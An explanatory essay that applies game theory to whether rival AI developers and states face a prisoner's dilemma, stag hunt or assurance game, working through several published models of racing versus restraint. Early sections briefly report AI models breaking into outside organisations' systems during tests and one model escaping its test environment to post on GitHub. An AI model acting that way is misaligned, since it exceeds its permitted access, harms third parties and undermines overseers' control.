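# Whether rival AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or an assurance game

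## The games and the choice they describe

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence, and the governments behind them, often say they would slow down for safety if their rivals did too. Commentators usually call this a prisoner's dilemma. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pressing on no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Other writers think the situation is closer to a stag hunt, or assurance game, in which each side would gladly hold back if it could count on the other to do so. The disagreement is about payoffs: how large the prize is, how bad it is to lose to a rival, how likely and how severe a catastrophe is, and what the rival does if one side stops.

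In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had compromised the systems of three outside organisations during security tests (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Suppose that two such developers, A and B, each have a stronger model in training. Each can restrain, which for now means holding the model back until its engineers understand what went wrong, or race, which means keeping to the schedule. Neither knows what the other will decide.

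Each side can race or restrain, which gives four outcomes. Game theorists label a player's payoffs T ("temptation") for racing while the other restrains, R ("reward") when both restrain, P ("punishment") when both race, and S ("sucker") for restraining while the other races. In each cell below, A's payoff comes before B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | R, R | S, T |
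| **A races** | T, S | P, P |

A payoff is a score for how much a player values an outcome, all things considered. It can reflect fear of catastrophe or concern for strangers as well as profit, so good intentions alone do not get a developer out of a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that players who rationally pursue any goals, selfish or not, may each achieve less than if they had not pursued them rationally. The definitions that follow depend only on the order of the four payoffs.

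A strategy is dominant if it gives a player more than the alternative, whatever the other player does. Developer A can check for one by comparing R with T (in case B restrains) and S with P (in case B races). A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone, though it can leave every player badly off. Mutual restraint is self-enforcing when it is a Nash equilibrium, which requires R to be at least as large as T for both developers.

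### Four orderings of the same payoffs

The prisoner's dilemma has the order T > R > P > S. With 4 for the best outcome and 1 for the worst:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. Racing is dominant for A, and by symmetry for B, so both race and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they restrained. A needs to know only its own payoffs to see that racing is better. A would race even with proof that B had stopped, because it would then get 4 instead of 3.

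Exchanging the values of T and R produces the stag hunt:

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now prefers to restrain if B restrains (4 against 3) and to race if B races (2 against 1), so neither choice is dominant. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both developers prefer mutual restraint. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Jervis (1978), distinguishes the games by motive, with players in a prisoner's dilemma having both offensive and defensive reasons to break ranks. In the letters used here, the offensive reason is the gain from getting T instead of R, and the defensive reason is the loss avoided by getting P instead of S, and players in a stag hunt have only the defensive one.

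Deadlock has the order T > P > R > S:

| Deadlock | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Racing is the dominant strategy here too, but both developers prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so they have nothing to negotiate. Two companies would have payoffs like these if they attributed the test incidents to a trivial bug and thought delay was very expensive.

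In harmony restraint is dominant. One ordering that produces it is R > T > S > P:

| Harmony | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

By restraining, A gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival restrains, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. A developer would rank the outcomes this way if it believed that a second racer adds so much danger that staying out is better even when its rival races.

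In these examples, swapping two neighbouring payoffs in the ranking turns deadlock into the prisoner's dilemma, a second swap turns that into the stag hunt, and a third produces harmony. A developer can therefore move from one game to the next by raising its estimate of the danger, even if nothing else changes.

The two developers may have different payoffs. Suppose A has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and B has those of the stag hunt. A races whatever B does. B would show restraint if A did, but if B knows how A ranks the outcomes, it can predict that A will race, so it races too. They end at 2, 2 although only A wanted to exploit the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests the name "common knowledge" prisoner's dilemma for such cases.

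### Where the names come from

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game with the payoff order T > R > P > S a hundred times. They wanted to see whether real people would settle on the Nash equilibrium, which was to defect in every round. The players did not always defect. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of the prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. In the story, a prosecutor tells each of two suspects that he will go free if he alone confesses. Confessing shortens a suspect's own sentence whatever his partner does, but both serve longer if both confess than if both stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the first printed use of the name "prisoner's dilemma" to a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

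The stag hunt goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's 1755 discourse on inequality. Hunters can catch a deer only if each stays at his post. When a hare passes within reach of one of them, he chases it and cares "very little about having caused his companions to lose theirs" (quoted in the John Templeton Foundation's *All the World's a Stag*). In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) assigned a payoff of 3 to catching a hare, whatever the others do, 4 to a share of the deer, and 0 to waiting for the deer alone. These payoffs make T and P equal, but Skyrms also accepts a version in which T is slightly higher than P because a lone hare hunter has no competition. A definition that covers both versions is R > T ≥ P > S.

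The term "assurance game" comes from the economist Amartya Sen's work on how much a society should save. Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, contrasted two situations. As Hammond (2008) explains in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, the "isolation paradox" is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, while in the "assurance problem" cooperating is the best choice if, and only if, everyone else cooperates. A single holdout therefore makes defection the better choice for all the rest. This matters for AI because it has more than two leading developers.

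A two-player game is an assurance game if R is the best payoff and P exceeds S, whether T is above or below P. Every stag hunt is therefore an assurance game. But a game with R = 4, P = 2, T = 1 and S = 0 is an assurance game and not a stag hunt, because T is below P. Such payoffs could arise if governments cut off the chip supply of a company that raced alone but did nothing when everybody raced. The terms are used loosely, however, and the Stanford Encyclopedia counts this case as a stag hunt too. Some authors use "trust dilemma" for the whole family.

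Jervis applied Rousseau's stag hunt to international politics. He ranked states' preferences as R > T > P > S, where R is general disarmament, T is being armed while others are not, P is an arms race, and S is being disarmed among armed neighbours. He also described the security dilemma, in which many of the measures that make one state safer make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy also threatened any country with a coast or colonies.

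One of Jervis's examples bears directly on arguments about AI. In a 1903 British army memorandum, W. G. Nicholson weighed whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. He considered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, and he favoured building. He did not mention the possibility that neither would build, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. In the table's notation, Nicholson had T, S and P but not R, the payoff if neither builds, and without R nobody can tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt.

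### What turns on the label

In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint is worth nothing by itself, since each side gains by breaking it, so something has to change the payoffs. Suppose A and B sign an agreement under which whoever races while the other restrains pays a fine worth 2. In the first numerical table, T drops from 4 to 2 while R stays at 3, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If the fine falls on anyone who races, whatever the other does, P also drops to 0, below S, and the result is a harmony game. Repeated dealings can have some of the same effect, because a developer that cheats today may be worse off for it in later rounds.

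An assurance game needs no fine for defecting. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, concludes that a treaty in a stag hunt strictly speaking needs no enforcement once both sides are sure of each other, and that the hard part is verification and assurance. Assurance may well be hard to achieve. Jervis lists reasons why a hunter who wants the deer might still expect another hunter to defect: the other might not understand the situation, might be unable to resist chasing a hare, or might distrust someone else in the party. Voicing this doubt gives the others more reason to expect a defection. How confident a hunter must be to cooperate depends on the game's four payoffs.

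The same institution can therefore have different effects in the two games. In a stag hunt, if an inspector confirms that B has stopped its training run, A has enough reason to stop too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the inspector's report is useful only if someone can act on it, by imposing a penalty or retaliating later.

### Companies, states and the meanings of restraint

"The AI race" can mean a contest among companies or one among states, which differ in what they stand to lose and in who can discipline them. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), describes overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, but models only two countries and assumes that governments steer their firms. A government can fine companies or set common rules for them, but states have no such authority over them, and Jervis starts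 from that fact. He also thought, however, that states were harder to destroy than individuals and could therefore be calmer about being cheated. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might remove that advantage. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, warned in 2024 that a country a few months behind could stay behind permanently.

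So states and companies may be playing different games. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that superintelligence presents states with a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They say the beliefs that make a state want to race, above all that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, also imply that racing risks war between great powers and loss of control over the AI. The United States and China could face a trust dilemma while companies in the same city remain in a prisoner's dilemma over customers and investors. The remedy would then be penalties for companies that race and reassurance between states. Many employees of AI companies seem to want governments to step in. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”* (2026), reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to back an international framework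 for limiting the pace of development. They wrote that, because of competitive pressure, any one company would lose too much by slowing down alone.

Restraint also has several meanings, with different payoffs. OpenAI paused a single unreleased model in July 2026 after it escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) describes a much larger pause, in which a company stops all its frontier training runs, perhaps stops its small-scale research on capabilities as well, and moves the staff to safety work and products. In the RAND model, restraint is only a "baseline" pace that does not sacrifice risk mitigation to speed, and exactly one country still ends up with artificial general intelligence, AI that can stand in for people at most tasks. In the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s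 Dilemma*, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence. R therefore stands for a slower contest with a winner in the RAND report and for no contest in the essay, so the same facts can lead to a different label in each.

Under Irving's pause, training resumes if the other companies fail to follow, a further feature that does not fit a two-by-two table. A developer that pauses on those terms chooses a rule for responding to its rival, and it must be able to bear S while it waits. Jervis described the same thing in arms races, where a state that can survive being cheated for a while can see what the other does before it moves. American opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb believed that their country was in this position, while the programme's advocates thought catastrophe almost certain if the Russians got the bomb first.

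### One description, two games

凤凰网's summary of an Axios article calls the slowdown problem a classic prisoner's dilemma for both companies and countries. AI might be safer if everyone slowed down together, but whoever slows down alone risks losing commercially, strategically and technologically. In the table's notation, R is greater than P and S is the outcome to avoid, but both are also true of a stag hunt. A prisoner's dilemma also requires that a developer would still prefer to race even if it were certain its rival would hold back, and fear of being left behind is not evidence of that preference.

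In Time in 2023, Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, rejected the comparison between AI development and an arms race. In the arms race Grace describes, both sides pay for weapons and neither gains, but stopping alone means losing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, though Grace does not call it one. Grace points out that a party to an arms race could always in theory get ahead and win, whereas with AI the winner may be the AI itself. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, restates the claim that going fast is not clearly good, even for a selfish party.

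In the *Time* article, Grace describes a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One man reasons that sprinting might drown them all, but that Bob might sprint anyway, and less carefully than he would. If he would stay put as long as Bob did, his motive is purely defensive, as in a stag hunt. Grace also allows that walking slowly could be best for each person. If that were true whatever Bob did, the game would be a harmony game. If the ice were thick enough that a lone sprinter would almost certainly get across and keep the riches, he would have reason to run even if he were sure Bob would not, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

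## How likely and how costly a catastrophe must be for restraint to hold

Whether to sprint across Grace's thin ice depends on how likely the ice is to break and how much the riches are worth. Vaughn Papenhausen, a philosophy teacher, works out the same trade-off for superintelligence in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. Each of two rivals either builds it or does not. If neither builds it, both get 0. If only one builds it, that side loses control of its AI with probability p, and both sides lose D. Otherwise the builder gets W and the other side gets L, which is negative if the winner uses its AI to take things from the loser. If both build it, each has an even chance of finishing first. Papenhausen assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe.

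The four payoffs follow:

- R = 0
- T = (1 − p)W − pD
- S = (1 − p)L − pD
- P = (T + S)/2

Mutual restraint is self-enforcing when T is no higher than R, which means that (1 − p)W is no more than pD. Rearranging gives a threshold for the probability of catastrophe:

p ≥ W/(W + D)

Since winning beats losing, T is higher than S, and P lies halfway between them. The order T > P > S therefore holds at any p below 1, and the type of game depends only on where R falls in that order. With W = 1, L = −1 and D = 9, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%:

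| | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| **R** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **P** | −0.45 | −0.90 | −1.80 |
| **S** | −1.40 | −1.80 | −2.60 |
| **Game** | prisoner's dilemma | boundary | stag hunt |

If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, a developer that knows its rival has stopped still gains 0.50 by building. At 20%, it would lose 1.00 by building, so it stops too. A warning sign that raised both developers' estimates from 5% to 20% would therefore make an agreement between them to stop self-enforcing, but a fivefold rise from 1% to 5% would leave them in a prisoner's dilemma.

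The threshold depends only on the ratio of D to W. It is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Papenhausen was replying to Hunter Ash, an opponent of slowing AI down, who had written that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". That is right only for someone who thinks a catastrophe would be no worse than winning would be good. Papenhausen considers a ratio of nine conservative, because a catastrophe would mean the complete loss of human control and probably extinction. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have publicly given probabilities of 10% or more, which would be enough at that ratio.

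### How much it matters who loses

L does not appear in the threshold, because neither side loses to a rival when both hold back, and a lone builder does not lose either. Suppose defeat is five times worse than in the table, so L = −5. At p = 20%, T is still −1.00 and R is still 0, while P falls to −3.40 and S to −5.80, so the game remains a stag hunt. As Papenhausen points out, the fear of losing never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma in this model. But each side needs more confidence in the other before it restrains, because restraining while the rival races is now 2.40 worse than racing as well, compared with 0.80 before.

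If losing is less bad, the game can become a deadlock. When L = 0, the loser is no worse off than if nobody had built anything. At p = 2%, T is then 0.80, P is 0.31, R is 0 and S is −0.18, so both sides prefer a race to mutual restraint. With L = 0, the game is a deadlock when p is below about 5.3%, a prisoner's dilemma from there to 10%, and a stag hunt above that. Unequal chances of winning can lead just one side to prefer a race. If L is −1 again but one developer has an 80% chance of winning, that developer prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint whenever p is below 6.25%, but its rival never does.

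Racing is always the best reply to racing in Papenhausen's basic model, however large D is. The rival's AI creates the risk p whether or not the player races, so pD appears in both P and S and cancels out when they are compared. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a similar result for deployment, where the point at which a player launches does not depend on the cost of disaster.

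The cancellation fails if a second racer adds its own risk. In a reply to a reader, Papenhausen accepts that harmony can then cover the whole upper range of probabilities. If both AIs get built and each has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 36%. With L = −1 and D = 9, P drops from −1.80 to −3.24, while S stays at −2.60 because only one AI exists if one side abstains. Restraint is then the better choice even against a rival that races. With these payoffs, this holds when the second AI's risk exceeds one in nine (about 11%).

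In this version, if L is −5, the second AI's risk must exceed 43% before a developer will stay out of a race that its rival has joined. Fear of losing can make a developer accept far more danger when its rival keeps racing, though it doesn't change what the developer does when its rival stops.

### A race that somebody always wins

In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, two countries choose only between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, and one of them always gets AGI. The country that gets it first receives payoff A, and the other receives payoff B. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared harm c, which covers loss of control, misuse and war between great powers. If both move at the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other still gets there first with probability x, which is below one half.

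Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the price is c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt if c is larger. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24:

| | Formula | c = 10 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 74 | 44 |
| **R** | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
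| **P** | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 20 |
| **S** | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 26 | −4 |

When c is 10, a country whose rival keeps to the baseline pace gets 74 by accelerating and 60 by holding back. When c is 40, it gets 44 by accelerating and still gets 60 by holding back. Abraham and colleagues call the second case a coordination game, and they treat it as seriously as the prisoner's dilemma in their title. Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In that game, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

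The payoff from losing, B, affects the RAND threshold but not Papenhausen's. In the RAND model, a country that holds back may lose even if its rival holds back too, so B is part of R. Suppose c is 25, just above the gain of 24 from accelerating. If B falls from 20 to 10, the gain rises to 27 and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Governments could also use B to make restraint easier to sustain. If the winner promised to share enough to raise B to 80, the gain would shrink to 6, and a c of 10 would be enough. Papenhausen's claim that fear of losing cannot create a prisoner's dilemma therefore holds for an agreement not to build, but not for an agreement to go slowly.

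Since AGI arrives whatever the countries do, c represents only the danger that haste adds. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, and its probability is 10% at the baseline pace and 14% at the accelerated one. The expected loss is 100 even if both countries keep to the baseline pace, and c is the additional 40 from accelerating. For someone who thinks AGI is 50% likely to end in disaster at either pace, c is zero. In this model that person accelerates, because restraint would reduce their chance of winning without making anyone safer.

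The cost is also the same whether one country accelerates or both do, which is why racing remains the best reply to racing. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their simplifications. With c at 40, the game would be harmony if a second accelerating country added more than 24 to the cost. They also extend the model to many rounds, in which the countries earn income from AI before AGI arrives.

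### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets the two states differ in strength. It aims to rebut the objection that a moratorium on superintelligence, however desirable, goes against each state's self-interest. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for such a moratorium.

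In their model, a "frontrunner" and a "laggard" each pause or race. If a racing state wins, its AI causes a catastrophe with probability 15%. If a pausing state wins, it causes none. A safe winner gets 1, so W = 1, and D is measured in multiples of that prize. The loser of a safe race gets between 0 and 1. A parameter σ stands for technological uncertainty: the lower it is, the more surely the more capable or faster state wins. Let q be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. In the letters used so far, the state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

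D ≥ (1 − L)/p × (1 − e^(−p/σ)) × q − 1

For two equally strong states (q = 0.5) in a winner-take-all race (L = 0) with σ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 1.6. A similar condition for pausing against a rival that races has a threshold of about 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race, in what Roussel and colleagues call the world of "Preemption", which includes the prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.6 and 8.9, in "Trust", each will pause if the other does. Above 8.9, in "Safe Harmony", each will pause even if the other races. A catastrophe five times as bad as victory is good would put the two states in a stag hunt.

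A smaller prize for coming first makes restraint easier. If the loser keeps 0.3 instead of nothing, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty has a similar effect, because a state that cuts corners is less sure of winning. With σ = 0.2, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2.

The results change when one state is well ahead. Suppose the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, with σ still at 0.1, L still at 0 and D at 2. The frontrunner then pauses even if the laggard races, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard races even if the frontrunner pauses, because racing is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this scenario "Subversion". The laggard joins the pause only if D reaches about 3.7, so whether restraint holds here depends on the state with less to gain from caution.

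Roussel and colleagues describe the choice as a moratorium, but in their equations a mutual pause still ends with one state winning safely. Two equal states that pause therefore each expect half the prize, or 0.5, which partly explains why the threshold for D is as low as 1.6. With the same 15% risk and W = 1, Papenhausen's formula requires a D of at least 5.7 for restraint to hold. A government that expected a pause only to postpone the danger would have much less reason to agree to one.

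In *The Selfish Moratorium*, its plain-language account of the paper, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven does not claim that states have reached the threshold. Current investment and rhetoric suggest that the major powers still think racing is worth the risk. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of a catastrophe is rising. They cite the 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, a poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park. This is good evidence of growing worry among researchers and the public, but weak evidence about the model, which depends on how leaders rate a catastrophe compared with victory. The power that would let an AI escape control also makes it worth having, and Abraham and colleagues warn that harms and rewards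 may be linked. If the value of victory (W) and the harm of a catastrophe (D) both double, Papenhausen's threshold does not change.

### Companies that care only about profit

A state might fear a catastrophe for the sake of its people, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh asked whether companies would hold back if they would lose only their own future profits in a disaster. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. There is no risk of disaster until the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster puts both firms out of business. Fudenberg and Koh call restraint "pacing", which means that the leading AI advances no faster than safety research.

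A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β. The "effective hazard" of racing is the constant rate of disaster that would give an endless race the same value to the firms as it actually has. If this hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting mutual restraint cannot be an equilibrium, because either firm would do better by racing forever. Between that value and (1 − g)α, both constant racing and mutual restraint are equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

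With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research sped up to g = 0.9, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, mainly because firms that kept pace with safety research would give up less growth. Companies can therefore move from a race to an assurance problem and then to safety even if they care nothing for the public. Fudenberg and Koh add that firms would find restraint easier if they did count the harm to others. But a company that has little profit to lose or heavily discounts the future could keep racing at a level of risk society would find intolerable.

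### What the status quo is worth

All these thresholds depend on R, the payoff a player gets when both sides hold back. Papenhausen sets R to 0, while in the two models of states, somebody still wins a slower race. For any value of R, Papenhausen's threshold becomes (W − R)/(W + D). With W = 1 and D = 9, an R of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 10% to 5%, and an R of −0.5 raises it to 15%.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says he thinks it is a mistake to treat a world without superintelligence as safe, since 170,000 people die every day in such a world from disease, ageing and other causes. He compares launching superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. If a successful superintelligence reduced everyone's mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If people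 otherwise have 40 years left on average, launching at once would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everybody is below 97%.

Papenhausen's formula gives the same answer with these inputs. Counted in years of life, W is 1,360 and D is 40, so W/(W + D) is 97%. The same formula can give a threshold of 10% or 97%, depending on the values of W and D. At 10%, a catastrophe is nine times as bad as success is good, and at 97% it is about 3% as bad. Even with Bostrom's way of counting, the threshold depends heavily on how much medicine achieves. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

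Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. Including them would raise D enormously, because extinction would also prevent all their lives. It could also raise W. One reader of Papenhausen's essay observed that a winner might shape the whole future according to its own values, which could make victory as good as doom is bad.

The 97% figure also comes from a choice between launching now and never launching, whereas most proposals for restraint are proposals to wait. Bostrom's later models include the option of waiting. In them, an average of 1 in 40 people die each year before launch, but safety research lowers the risk at launch. If the risk today is 20%, a year's delay improves the average person's prospects if it brings the risk below roughly 18%. The best delays in these models are usually a matter of years, and Bostrom often recommends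 moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. However, these models assume a single decision-maker. With a rival, R would be the value of a later, safer launch by either side, and each would have to believe that the other was also waiting.

### Leaders who want to live longer

The people who decide may have more to gain from speed than the people they govern. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick should, other things equal, prefer an earlier launch. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% today, a leader with about ten years left and a 10% chance of dying in any given year has a better chance of surviving to see a safe superintelligence by waiting a year only if the wait cuts that risk to below about 11%. For the average person, as above, a cut to 18% was enough. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches the related conclusion that selfish actors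 who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

It is uncertain whether leaders think this way. In the discussion below the essay, Papenhausen doubted that government officials take life extension into account but thought the heads of AI companies very well might. A reader replied that decision-makers will start to do so at about the same time as they start to take existential risk seriously, because both follow from believing that superintelligence is possible. If that is right, a warning sign that persuades a leader of AI's power could raise W along with p, and the threshold would rise as the estimated risk approached it. Older people also do not necessarily favour acceleration. *Full speed ahead*, whose author is 58 and fears being killed by AI before 65, calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and criticises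 Bostrom for defending it.

Unlike the other prizes, longer life might also go to the loser. If a rival's safe AI would cure a leader's diseases just as well as a domestic one, L is almost as high as W. If p is also low enough, both sides prefer a race to a world in which nobody builds, and the result is deadlock. A treaty would offer such leaders little, however well inspectors enforced it, unless it promised a safer launch later.

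### Numbers that nobody can measure

Roussel and colleagues defend their 15% with surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad, and an earlier survey put the total risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. These figures cover AI's effects in general, but the model requires an estimate of the risk that racing creates and a pause removes. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the surveys are subject to considerable uncertainty.

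Whether the chance of catastrophe is 5% or 15% can change which game the developers are in. In Papenhausen's model, restraint is self-enforcing at 5% only if a catastrophe is at least 19 times as bad as winning is good. At 15%, a ratio of 5.7 is enough. A leader who puts the ratio at ten is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma at 5% and a stag hunt at 15%, and no test result is likely to settle which estimate is right. D is even harder to estimate because it expresses how much someone cares about an outcome. Two well-informed governments could still disagree about D even if better science narrowed the range for p.

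The two countries do not need to agree on how likely or how costly a catastrophe would be, but each has to be above its own threshold. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries share one assessment of the risks. If one country put c at 10 and the other at 40 in the example above, only the first would have prisoner's dilemma payoffs, but both would accelerate.

Papenhausen also uses the same p for a lone builder as for two rivals in a close contest, but a developer whose only serious competitor had stopped could take more care. Suppose its risk is 5% when building alone and 20% in a contested race. With W = 1 and D = 9, it would gain 0.50 by breaking an agreement not to build, even though it regarded an open race as a disaster. Mutual restraint therefore enforces itself only if building looks too dangerous even to a developer with no close rival.

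## Whether holding back prevents the catastrophe or leaves it to the rival

A developer may think that building AGI is too dangerous and still build it, because it expects its rival to do so anyway. Holding back would then leave the danger in place and give the rival the prize. Hunter Ash makes this argument in the post that Papenhausen responds to. Ash writes that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and can fire back if attacked. But people who fear AGI see building it as the same act as firing it, Ash argues, and a country whose rival secretly builds a safe AGI has nothing to retaliate with.

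The finance scholar David Tan turned this worry into a formal result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026). Tan concludes that making a shared catastrophe worse does not deter a race that has already begun.

### Why the cost of catastrophe cancels out

In Tan's model, two states compete to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first, the leader, pays an investment cost I. With probability p its AI causes a catastrophe, which costs each state D. Otherwise the AI is worth V, of which the other state, the follower, gets a share k and the leader keeps the rest. The expected payoffs are:

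- Leader: (1 − k)(1 − p)V − pD − I
- Follower: k(1 − p)V − pD

The follower has deployed nothing, but it suffers the catastrophe all the same, so pD appears in both lines. A state wants to go first if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. Subtracting one from the other removes pD, and as long as k is below one half, the condition becomes

V > I / [(1 − 2k)(1 − p)]

This is the preemption threshold, and D is not in it. D does appear in the condition for deployment to have a positive expected value:

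V > (I + pD) / [(1 − k)(1 − p)]

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because a state there deploys even though it expects to lose by it.

Suppose the investment cost is 1, the follower gets no share of the prize (k = 0), the chance of catastrophe is 20% and each state's loss in a catastrophe is D = 100. The preemption threshold is then a prize of 1/0.8 = 1.25, but deployment has positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 21/0.8 = 26.25. With a prize of 10, the leader's expected payoff is 8 − 20 − 1 = −13 and the follower's is −20, so each state would rather deploy than wait. If D rises to 1,000, the preemption threshold stays at 1.25 but the break-even prize rises to 251.25, so the suicide region between them grows.

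The probability of catastrophe mostly cancels out, but it still has a weak effect because a leader collects the prize only if its AI is safe. With a prize of 10, a state would keep trying to go first until the chance of catastrophe reached 90%.

A loss that falls on the leader alone does not cancel out. Tan suggests requiring whoever deploys to post collateral in advance. In the example, a bond of 25 that the leader loses if its AI proves unsafe would raise the preemption threshold from 1.25 to 7.5. The bond would have to be 2D, twice the loss from global ruin, to stop every deployment that leaves the two states worse off in total, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much. Sharing the prize also raises the threshold. Tan expects that without a change like these to the payoffs, even a serious AI accident would do little to slow the race.

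### The suicide region is a stag hunt

Tan compares leading with following, but there is a third possibility, which is that nobody deploys. Suppose that outcome is worth 0 to both states, and that each has an even chance of being first if both try to deploy. With the same numbers as before, Tan's model gives these payoffs:

| | V = 1 | V = 10 | V = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | −20.2 | −13 | 3 |
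| **R** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **P** | −20.1 | −16.5 | −8.5 |
| **S** | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| **Game** | harmony | stag hunt | prisoner's dilemma |

With a prize of 10, well inside the suicide region, a state that expects its rival to wait gets 0 by waiting and −13 by deploying. Both states waiting is therefore an equilibrium, and so is the race that Tan describes. This holds throughout the region, where a state does better by deploying than by following, but worse than if neither deploys. The prisoner's dilemma starts only where the suicide region ends, at a prize of 26.25.

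When D rises from 100 to 1,000, a prize of 30 no longer produces a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to wait becomes self-enforcing. Tan's result therefore agrees with Papenhausen's, in which D also matters only to a side whose rival is holding back. Tan and Papenhausen disagree about which equilibrium to expect.

Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence supports this reading. Tan assumes that the side that waits in a nuclear standoff survives, so its payoff is about 0 instead of −pD. The threshold for a first strike then rises with D, and with the numbers above it would be 26.25, exactly the value at which deploying AGI starts to be worthwhile. Whether a catastrophe deters therefore depends entirely on what happens to the side that waits.

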